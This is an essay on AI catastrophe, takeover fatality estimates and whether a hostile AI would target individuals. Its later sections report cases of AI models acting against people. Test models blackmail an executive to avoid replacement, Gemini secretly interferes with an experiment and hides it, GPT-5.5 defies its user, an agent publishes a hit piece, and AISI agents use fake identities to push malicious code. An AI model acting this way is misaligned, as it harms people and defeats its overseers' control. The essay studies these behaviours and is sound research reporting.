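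In a pandemic, timing matters even more, because staying at home protects a household only if it starts before anyone there has caught the disease. War is harder to prepare for, because how close a family lives to a target may matter more than what supplies it has stored, and few people can choose where to live on that basis.

Survivors of such disasters would face a lasting enemy only if the AI's goal was to kill people and its machines had also survived. If a person had used AI to design a virus, or a system had caused the damage while pursuing an unrelated goal, as the agents did at Hugging Face, survivors would face hunger, disease or radiation, but not continued attacks.

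AI has not yet caused a disaster of this size, so nobody can calculate how often it will. But people have long experience of blackouts, epidemics and wars with other causes, and a household's needs in these events depend little on the cause.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack or a sudden shortage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious but more important reason, it argues, is that these systems have always needed human work. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Someone can buy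 a cup of coffee because strangers earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer can earn money doing something useful for others.

AI that did nearly all work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that did not. Fewer people would train for work they expected machines to take over, which would increase the need for machines. As wages shrank, people would lose influence over what the economy produced. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that gained from replacing people could also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent it.

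Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains they need to live might not be maintained. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

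Stored food would not help in relative disempowerment, because the shops would be full. In absolute disempowerment people might well go hungry, but the shortage would have no natural end. After a year, a family that had stored a year's food would be in the same position as its neighbours, with no income and still unable to afford land or energy. Property that kept earning money would help more, for as long as courts and governments protected it. But states have seized property before, as the paper points out, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to respect their rights.

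*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which the wide use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford what they need to survive. It suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, neither of which a household can do alone. The paper also describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. If the process ended that way, supplies could help during the final crisis, but not in the years before it.

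The two American percentages are data, but they show only how much the economy has depended on people so far. The prediction that this will change, with such consequences, is inferred from incentives. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because voters who had lost their jobs might halt the process while their votes still counted, or falling wages might leave companies without customers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politics would reliably slow or stop the process, because the companies replacing workers would be gaining political influence at the same time.

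### Reasons an AI might spare people

If AI systems took over, people's survival would depend mostly on the systems' goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a familiar case for the worst outcome, which is that an AI would have little reason to "leave clever antagonists" behind it. One reply is that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but that the chance of this is nearer 50% than 99%.

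In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that an AI with complete power would kill everyone if it had no reason at all to keep people alive. Its factories might kill people by boiling the oceans or using up the living world for energy and materials, so it probably wouldn't need to attack them.

But such an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak preference for human survival, perhaps left over from training, might therefore be enough. Someone else, perhaps aliens the AI met later, might also reward it for sparing people. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot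 communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. He mentions these possibilities without defending them in detail.

He also gives several reasons why a weak preference might fail to save people. An impatient AI might care a great deal about a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing to expand, with none willing to fall behind. An AI might also neglect to save people, much as organisations neglect minor goals even when they are easy to achieve. A weak preference would also do little to stop an AI from killing people to win or keep power, or because it actively wanted them dead.

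A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks there is at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. The commenter argues that training good enough to produce real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover. An AI that took over would be more likely to have a distorted version of that concern, and might be satisfied with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. No experiment has settled which estimate is closer, and the gap is large enough to change the forecast.

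### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt divides the danger from a takeover into three parts:

- **Industrial expansion** has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, which includes a 15% chance of killing everyone.
- **The takeover itself** kills about 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction. The chance that it kills everyone is about 5%.
- **An active wish to kill or alter people** has about an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

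Together, with some rounding, these give a 25% chance of extinction if AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

About half of these expected deaths occur in futures where other people survive. Greenblatt defines death and extinction more broadly than people usually do. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain against their will so thoroughly that they become a very different person. He counts a future as extinction if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover, so people alive today might grow old even in some of those futures. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

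Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made comparable guesses in 2023. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, so most people die in about half of takeovers. He added a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, for example in a more destructive war. Nearly half of the risk of mass death in these figures therefore comes without a takeover. Christiano later explained that he had loosely treated the 9% as a chance of extinction too, which weakens the support these figures give for preparation. His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, with or without mass death.

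A later response to Greenblatt put expected deaths in a takeover much higher, at around 89%. The writer thought some misaligned AIs might turn on people after their understanding of the world changed drastically, without weighing the consequences. The writer's overall forecast comes close to the view that everyone lives or everyone dies. It gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive, and an 8% chance of something in between. Even so, at least 80 million people would survive in more than a fifth of the futures where over 1% die.

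All these figures are judgements, unlike the incident totals, which are counts of past events. Christiano said that only his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans had built was related to his work, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He and Greenblatt both put the figure at about half, but their agreement is not strong confirmation. A researcher who had reached numbers similar to Christiano's thought the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

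Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. That is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a takeover, since it would be terrible in either case. But a household deciding whether to prepare needs to know how people would die and whether preparing would affect who survived.

Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a slight preference for human survival might destroy the biosphere but keep people alive in a shelter it provided, where their own supplies would hardly matter. In a gentler takeover, most people might stay in their homes, but the AI would control the food, energy and land and set the terms on which they lived. A household could do little in advance to improve those terms.

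The deaths that a household might avoid are mostly those in the struggle for power. Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble securing victory without killing them. Such an AI would also be less able to search for people who had isolated themselves. By his figures, deaths short of extinction during the takeover itself make up at most about a third of all expected deaths, and a household could hope to avoid only some of them. He also expects that failed attempts along the way might kill many people, for instance through a pandemic. A family that survived a failed attempt would not face a victorious AI afterwards unless a later attempt succeeded.

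## Would a hostile AI single out people who prepare or resist?

Isolation and stored food might carry a family through a struggle for power between people and AI. Some people fear that such precautions, or open opposition to AI, would instead put the family in danger. They are worried about selective targeting, meaning harm aimed at particular people because of what they do or could do, as opposed to harm that falls on everyone. Their argument has four premises:

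1. A hostile AI would rank people by how much they threaten it.
2. It could find out who is preparing or resisting.
3. Visible preparation or resistance would raise a person's rank.
4. A higher rank would leave that person worse off than someone who had done nothing.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If the AI is going to kill everyone anyway, a person it targets early only dies somewhat sooner than they otherwise would.

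### SurvivalBlog's version

James Wesley Rawles, the American survivalist author who founded the website SurvivalBlog, makes the argument most clearly. In *AI*, a post on the site from the summer of 2026, he writes that he has been "too publicly outspoken" against AI and will therefore probably be a target. He tells readers to avoid his mistake and stay unnoticed.

Rawles thinks stored food, fuel and solar power would let a household live independently while raising little suspicion, and that the household could also feed people who were resisting. He warns about opposing AI under one's own name, but he does not conclude that the danger of being noticed is a reason to stop preparing.

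In an undated post, apparently from late 2025 or early 2026, the editor of SurvivalBlog describes how an AI might identify people as threats. It could compile a "file" on him from his books, thousands of blog posts and hundreds of interviews. He also expects AI systems to use payment or blackmail to get people to act for them, even as assassins.

A third post, SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, describes a worst case in twelve daily steps, though Rawles says it might take anywhere from minutes to years. The AI escapes on the first day and controls nearly all surveillance systems by the third. It then bribes or blackmails leaders, takes over the media and loots banks. On the tenth day it ruins people who call for resistance by emptying their accounts and forging embarrassing videos of them. The post dates from about the start of May 2026, since the site's archive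 lists it next to SurvivalBlog's *Preparedness Notes for Friday — May 1, 2026* (2026).

None of the three posts gives an example of an AI harming a critic for criticising it. Rawles supports his predictions with news reports, science fiction and biblical prophecy. He mentions AI systems that came up with ways to blackmail managers to avoid deletion, but those managers were targets because of their power over the system, not their opinions about AI.

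### When it would pay to act against one person

A simple model helps to separate these cases. Suppose an AI acts against a person only if

d × V > c

where d is how much the act would raise the AI's chance of success, V is what success is worth to it, and c is the cost of the act, including the risk of exposure. The test resembles the one for hunting down survivors after a takeover. The difference is that this AI has not yet won, so it could lose everything if people found out what it was doing.

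The numbers below are invented. V is 1,000,000 units, and the act is a physical attack.

| Person | d | d × V | c | Would an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who can shut the system down | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Well-known campaigner | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | No |
| Household with a full larder | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 50 | No |

In this example, the engineer's c is 5,000 because an attack has a one in 200 chance of exposing the AI and ruining its plans. The campaigner's c is twice as high because police and journalists would look closely at the death of a famous opponent. The household's c is low because hardly anyone would suspect an AI, but attacking the household would not be worthwhile even if its d were 10,000 times larger.

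The engineer ranks first because of leverage, which is a person's ability to hinder an AI system, for example through access, official position or expertise. Political views don't matter here, because an engineer who admired the system but could switch it off would be just as much of an obstacle. The employer's records would show who had access, however discreet the engineer was.

The campaigner's result changes if the AI has a method with a lower c. Suppose a forged video would do half as much for the AI as an attack, so that d × V is 50, and c is only 10. The AI would then gain by discrediting the campaigner. This is the kind of harm Rawles imagines on the tenth day, and the targeting argument is more convincing for smears and fraud than for murder. But either kind of attack might also win the campaigner sympathy and new supporters. In that case d would be negative, and the AI would do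 better to leave the campaigner alone even if c were zero.

The stored food itself would endanger the household only if c fell within a very small range. Suppose the neighbours have no stored food and their d is half as large, so their d × V is 0.0005 instead of 0.001. The AI leaves both families alone if c is above 0.001 and attacks both if c is below 0.0005. It attacks only the family with stored food if c is between those two figures.

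The model assumes that the AI estimates d correctly. An AI that mistook a year's supply of rice for a sign of planned sabotage might attack a harmless family. A capable AI could probably learn about the rice from card payments and delivery records, which makes the argument's second premise fairly plausible. Working out why the family had stored it would be harder, because people also store food in case of storms or because they live far from a shop.

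### Strong, weak and hidden systems

A hostile AI would single out people who prepare or resist only if it could reach individuals and still had reason to care what they did. Many of the systems people fear would not meet both conditions.

An AI that could kill everyone at once would not need to single out people who prepare or resist. The attack in *AI 2027* would kill people who had welcomed the AI along with people who had campaigned against it. This is also a difficulty for Rawles, who thinks extinction or near-extinction is more likely than not once an AI turns against humanity. In most of those futures, having spoken out would make little difference to what happened to him.

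A weaker AI would have to choose its targets because its money, computing power and human helpers would be limited. It would gain the most by targeting people who could help stop it, such as an engineer with access to the servers, an official who could order a shutdown or an investigator about to discover what it was doing. Families who had merely stored food would have no such power, and attacking them one by one would use up resources and leave the AI's real opponents free to act.

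A hidden AI would also have to avoid attention, and every attack on an individual leaves traces that someone might follow. Rawles, for example, has told his readers that they will know AI has passed the point of no return if several AI critics die mysteriously. A reader who learns of such deaths may therefore suspect an AI at once, even if no AI was involved, and the suspicion would be strongest if the victims were famous.

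This protection is weaker against harm that looks ordinary. Criminals already empty bank accounts and spread forged videos, so a hidden AI might do the same to an opponent without causing much alarm. Even then, it would have reason to do so only if it expected to gain more from silencing that person than from using the same effort elsewhere.

### When being noticed would do harm

Being visible would be most dangerous if an AI no longer had to hide and could easily punish individuals, but still needed people to obey it or had reason to stop them organising. This might happen after a takeover that left most people alive, or during a long conflict in which the AI controlled some regions or institutions. Like an occupying army, it would then have a reason to punish people who resisted and to show everyone else that obedience kept them safe.

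Someone with a public record of opposition could be worse off than their neighbours in such a world, even if they had stopped speaking out long ago, because their old posts, petitions and interviews would still be available. A human government that used AI to watch its citizens could create the same danger without any loss of control.

Storing supplies would be less risky than opposing the AI, because so many people store them for other reasons. A public promise to fight the machines is much harder to explain away, and so is weapons training with a group that has made such a promise. Rawles may also be too confident that an independent household would raise little suspicion. If nearly everyone else stayed connected, a family that suddenly stopped using phones and bank cards might stand out.

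All this concerns a future in which the AI is already very powerful. Whether the danger is a reason to keep quiet today also depends on how much speaking out could help prevent that future.

### Whether staying out was safer in civil wars

People who advise others to stay unnoticed assume that staying out of a conflict is safer than taking part. There is some evidence for this from wars between people, but none from a war against an AI.

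The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, distinguishes two kinds of violence by how attackers choose their victims. In selective violence, they try to establish what each person has done, while in indiscriminate violence they punish people for belonging to a group or living in a certain place. People can avoid selective violence by not doing what the attackers punish, but innocence doesn't protect them from indiscriminate violence. In occupied Athens, for example, German patrols more than once responded to a soldier's death by shooting the first fifty people who came down the street.

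Selective violence requires detailed information about individuals, which is hard to collect. Kalyvas argues that armed groups turn to indiscriminate violence largely because it takes fewer resources. He expects more of it where the groups have little information or are far stronger than their opponents. This counts against the targeting argument, since an AI with overwhelming power would have less reason to distinguish its enemies from everyone else.

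Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argued that staying out of a rebellion could be just as dangerous as joining. Many theories of rebellion instead assume that joining is risky while everyone shares the benefits of victory, so a sensible person stays at home and lets others fight. Kalyvas and Kocher quote a Greek villager who remembered a German raid that caught only men with no links to the partisans. Those with links were sleeping outside the village, as they did every night.

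For more systematic evidence they used records of the Phoenix Program, through which the United States and South Vietnam tried to identify and eliminate secret agents of the Vietcong, the communist insurgents. Officials recorded suspects' names, aliases and birthplaces, and fingerprints and photographs if they had them. From 1971 they classed a suspect as "confirmed" if at least three independent sources, or one they considered irrefutable, had identified that person as an agent. The suspects then fared very differently:

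| Outcome | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

A suspect was about four and a half times as likely to die if the evidence against them was weak. Kalyvas and Kocher think this is because most confirmed suspects really were agents. The Vietcong could warn its members of raids and provide safe houses, escape routes and food. Innocent people had no such help and often saw no reason to hide. Kalyvas and Kocher used a simple mathematical model to estimate that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. For deaths alone, their lowest estimate was 4.7 innocent people per agent.

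Some of the mistakes came from private quarrels. According to an American adviser, one informant freed his family from three generations of debt by reporting its creditors as Vietcong. Age and sex mattered too. The program killed about 22% of unconfirmed men aged 18 to 44 but only 9% of those who were younger or older. A hostile AI that relied on similarly rough profiles could harm people who prepare even if it never assessed them individually. It might treat everyone who owned a rifle, remote land and a generator as a likely resister.

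The Phoenix figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (2015) describes the program's information-gathering as "scattered and disjoint", with local chiefs often keeping their own records. The database also doesn't show when officials added or confirmed a name. Some suspects may have been confirmed only because they lived long enough for evidence to build up. Kalyvas and Kocher can't rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because officials kept updating prisoners' files but rarely confirmed the prisoners as agents.

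Officials had a current address for nearly 64% of the confirmed suspects and less than 1% of the unconfirmed ones, yet more than half of the unconfirmed suspects were killed or captured under the program. Some of them may have been entered in the files only after soldiers had shot or arrested them. If that happened often, the table compares people officials were looking for with people who had already been found, and the estimates of innocent victims would need revising.

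Kalyvas and Kocher also collected figures from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, where they could compare fighters with the rest of the rural population. Between September 1943 and September 1944, German troops and allied Greek militias killed 353 civilians there, and communist-led rebels killed 372. They estimate that 4.8% of civilian men of military age died, compared with 4.25% of local fighters from the two sides.

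That difference is too small to show that fighting was safer. With only about 800 local fighters, five more deaths among them would have reversed it. The figures also leave out 15 local rebels who died in the battle for Athens that December, after the Germans had gone. Still, civilian men faced a risk close to that of the fighters, which suggests that staying out was not a dependable way to survive.

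### How far the comparison goes

Vietcong agents worked in secret and had an organisation to protect them. Someone who opposes AI under their own name isn't hidden and may have no such organisation. A family that has quietly stored food is hidden, but has nobody to warn it of a raid. The war records therefore don't show that public opposition is safe, though they give some reason to doubt that people who have done nothing will be left in peace.

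The comparison works best if the AI wants to govern people. Kalyvas limits his theory to conflicts in which at least one side seeks to control the population, and excludes campaigns meant only to exterminate or expel it. An AI that wanted people's land or energy would have no reason to reward obedience.

Kalyvas's theory also relies on the presence of a rival. He conjectures that indiscriminate violence usually backfires in civil wars because it drives people to the other side for protection, though he makes an exception where one side is much stronger. A superintelligence without rivals might fit that exception. Frightened people would have no other side to join, so it could punish indiscriminately without strengthening an enemy.

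An AI might also know far more about individuals than the officials of the Phoenix Program did. It could search messages and bank records instead of relying on jealous neighbours, and if it made fewer mistakes, staying out of the conflict would protect people better. But when resisters are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most suspects are innocent. In an invented population of one million that includes 1,000 resisters, suppose an AI correctly identifies 99% of the resisters and wrongly suspects 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 990 resisters and 9,990 other people, so about ten in every eleven people on it would not be resisters. If it wrongly suspected only one person in 10,000, the list would include about 100 innocent people, and staying out of the conflict would protect people much better.

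A hostile AI would be less accurate at identifying people who prepare or resist if it depended on human helpers, as Rawles expects. People could report their neighbours to an AI because of debts or grudges, just as people have reported neighbours to armies for those reasons.

### Trying to please a future AI

If opposing AI could make someone a target, supporting it might seem to offer protection. In SurvivalBlog's worst-case scenario, the AI cripples the economies of nations that refuse to cooperate, while nations that accept its plans become much richer.

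People in civil wars often cooperated with whichever side was in control, whatever they thought of it. Kalyvas describes Macedonian villages in the early twentieth century that declared themselves Greek or Bulgarian depending on whose fighters had last visited. Cooperating could keep people safe if the armed group wanted their cooperation, could recognise it and could defend the area. Where two groups were still competing for control, helping one could bring punishment from the other.

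A person who tries to please a future AI has to guess which system will win and what it will want. They must also hope that it will reward past help when it no longer needs any. Being harmless would not distinguish them from most other people, who also pose almost no threat. It also would not protect them from an AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which kills people simply for being in its way. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might spare its supporters, but it would probably also spare people who had not supported it.

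Actively helping a hostile AI could be more dangerous than doing nothing. While the AI was still weak and hidden, it would have a reason to treat its human helpers well, because it needed them. But anyone who had carried out its secret instructions would also know enough to expose it, which would give it a stronger reason to act against a former helper than against a stranger who had stockpiled food.

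## What AI systems have done to people who stood in their way

AI systems have acted against particular people in laboratory tests and in a few real-world incidents. These cases are more direct evidence than human wars of how a hostile AI would treat individuals, though the systems were far weaker than those in takeover scenarios. The cases give some idea of whom an AI acts against and why. For a person deciding whether to keep a low profile, it also matters how the system got its information about the target, what harm followed, and whether being less visible would have prevented it.

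### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of what AI agents do when someone is about to replace them or keep them from their goal. A blog post of the same name by the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version of the test. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

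The full study covered 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional company where an executive called Kyle plans to wipe the model, and the emails again reveal an affair. Grok 3 Beta, a model from xAI, reasoned that using the affair against Kyle would be risky and unethical but might be the most effective way to make him delay. VentureBeat reported that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's.

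When the researchers left out the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. So knowing something embarrassing about Kyle was rarely enough to lead them to blackmail him. Kyle became a target because he was about to do something to the model. The scenario did not depend on his opinion of AI in general.

The researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' choices to force certain behaviour (Fortune, 2025). The percentages are evidence that many models, built by competing companies, would blackmail a user under enough pressure, but they don't measure how likely an AI system at work is to do so.

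Kyle is fictional, so the blackmail hurt nobody. A real executive in his position would have been noticed even if he had kept quiet about AI, because his job made him a threat to the model. He would have been safer if he had kept his private life out of the company's email.

### Why the models did it, and what newer ones do

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model answered a user and took no actions of its own, but the test put it in charge of an email account. With little training for that situation, the model fell back on what it had absorbed from the huge body of text it first learned from. It treated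 the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, like the many science fiction stories in which AIs fight back when someone tries to switch them off.

Two findings support this explanation. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if it were playing another character. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

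The explanation suggests that better training can remove much of the behaviour, which is partly comforting for people who fear that an AI would single them out. But fiction also contains machines that hunt down human rebels, and a model that slipped into that role might treat someone as an enemy to fit the story, even if the person could do it no harm. This is speculation, but it is one way the previous section's argument about leverage could fail.

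A model trained to pass the test can still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

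*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a way of prompting models to reason about ethical problems, ran into a related difficulty when it tried to repeat the study using the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused to take part in the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or hit a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. Newer models may have become safer, or they may have learned the expected response from public discussion of the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training came before the original study was published.

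In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI working in a research laboratory objects to an experiment, but the project's leader overrules it and stops it from raising the matter again in the team's discussions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models hid interference in none of their 200 runs combined, although they quite often intervened without permission and told the team.

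In these runs, the models interfered with the experiment but left the project's leader alone. An AI that can quietly change the work has less need to pressure the person in charge, and attacking her might have exposed the interference.

Another scenario did end with models acting against a person. The founder of a failing company asks an AI on his laptop to help him hide a payment to himself from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly went along with this. In another, it passed information from the laptop to a lawyer, and later warned the investors even though he had told it to stop. It acted against its own user because it had found signs of fraud. A model could therefore target someone for apparent wrongdoing even if they weren't obstructing any task, which might worry innocent people if a model misread their records.

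Lynch and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, since they deliberately searched for failures and often adjusted the scenarios to the models they tested. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, and that possibility may have influenced some of its behaviour.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change to make the code run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives AI models tools and broad permissions to act for their owners. Shambaugh rejected the change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused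 Shambaugh of prejudice.

The technology site The Decoder reported that the agent had first researched Shambaugh's background. The agent's post, about 1,100 words long, attacked his character. Shambaugh gives the actual reasons for his decision in his series of articles, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this problem aside so that beginners could learn from it. The project later decided that the improvement was not worth having anyway.

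The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously some days later. He wrote that he had set it up as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. He had told it to find and fix errors, reply to comments and write a blog about its work, and he usually sent it only a few words at a time. He denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent told him about the hostile reactions, he told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that he apologised to Shambaugh but never explained why he had let the agent run for six more days.

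The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an "asshole". The operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. He may have written them, or the agent may have added them, since it could edit its own file.

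Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him at 75%. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is the agent's activity record, which shows it working for 59 hours without a break and publishing the attack eight hours in. He also argues that the post was too long and well researched for a person to have written by hand so quickly. But the operator is anonymous and could have messaged the agent at any point, and no outsider has seen the full logs.

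Shambaugh thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace in either case. That is true for the victims, but the answer matters considerably to the question of whom AI systems choose to act against. If the operator ordered the post, the case shows only that a person can use an AI to harass someone, not what an AI would do by itself.

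Gizmodo criticised press coverage for giving the impression that the agent had a mind and a desire to hurt people. The article pointed out that the agent's other posts read as though someone had told it to find an insight in every small repair. The attack may also have come from following instructions. The agent had orders to blog about its work and answer comments, and some of that work had just been rejected. A file telling it to stand its ground would then have been enough to prompt the attack, without a grudge against Shambaugh or any plan beyond getting its code accepted.

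The incident harmed Shambaugh's reputation and took up his time. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his account. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI to him, and had to withdraw it. The agent did not get its code into matplotlib, and it later published an apology.

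Shambaugh had already been unusually careful about his privacy. He says he had thought about what he posted under his real name, got his details removed from companies that sell personal data, and frozen his credit reports. This may have left the agent less to use, but it didn't prevent the attack, because he had rejected the code in public and under his own name. A pseudonym would have protected him better. He thinks he was also lucky to know how such agents worked. He recognised at once that no obsessive human was after him, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply.

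### Fake identities and an unnamed maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a more deliberate attempt in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve problems in a simulated computer network. The institute had given them internet access and turned off some of the safety filters that released models have. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the simulation. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

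In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and help to write. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered carrying on under another name. It also sent other people messages, some with harmful files. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who had grown suspicious opened it only in a secure environment.

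The agent was trying to solve the problem AISI had set. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which probably encouraged them to look for one that wasn't permitted. AISI says the error doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or forbidden them to.

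The maintainer had not opposed AI, as far as the report shows, and had not obstructed the agent when it began focusing on the project. The agent needed an approval that only a maintainer could give. Unlike in Shambaugh's case, the pressure began before anyone had refused anything.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the model failed only because people were vigilant. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI adds that the model may not have fully recognised that the people were real. If it thought it was in a simulation, it might or might not have been less ruthless with people it knew were real, and AISI's analysis is mixed on this.

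A lower profile would have done little to help the maintainer. Open-source projects list the people who work on them so that strangers can offer improvements, and an agent that needed an approval could have approached someone else who could give it. Precautions at AISI would have protected people better. The institute says it is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block unauthorised actions as they happen.

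### Bing's threats in 2023

A chatbot threatened individual users before these agents existed. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a user, had helped uncover its confidential instructions. The chatbot accused him of violating its trust, and when he claimed he could shut it down, it told him he might face legal consequences, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. It also told the philosophy professor Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the recording of the exchange that Lazar posted.

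The same report does not mention the chatbot acting on these threats. The chatbot also claimed to have spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams, but there was no evidence that it had. Microsoft admitted that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the system stray from its intended behavior. The threats may well have been an early example of an AI continuing a dramatic story, since the human writing used to train a chatbot would have included many threats in similar scenes.

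Still, less visibility would have made the clearest difference with Bing. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's behaviour, says it searched users' Twitter feeds and threatened them after finding posts about their efforts to probe its secrets. It would have found nothing about someone who had not posted or had posted under another name. But the people it threatened were already talking to it and had been probing that particular system, and it did not go looking for critics of AI who had never used it.

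### Obstacles and opponents

Apart from the fraudulent founder, the people in these cases had either got in the way of a particular system or could give it something it needed. The same was true of Hugging Face, which the agents broke into for information about their test. Shambaugh's case comes closest to an attack on an opponent of AI, because the agent accused him of prejudice for insisting on human involvement. But it noticed him only when he rejected its code, and an agent looking for enemies of AI could have chosen much better-known people.

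This fits the prediction that an AI would act first against people with leverage, but the agents judged poorly whether an attack was worthwhile. MJ Rathbun damaged a man's reputation over a minor improvement that nobody needed, and the attack didn't get it accepted. Publishing another blog post took the agent almost no effort. When attacking is that easy, even trivial leverage may provoke an attack, and the people most exposed are those whose work includes refusing things. Software maintainers are the first known examples. As more organisations and individuals use agents, website moderators, auditors and officials who handle applications could end up in the same position.

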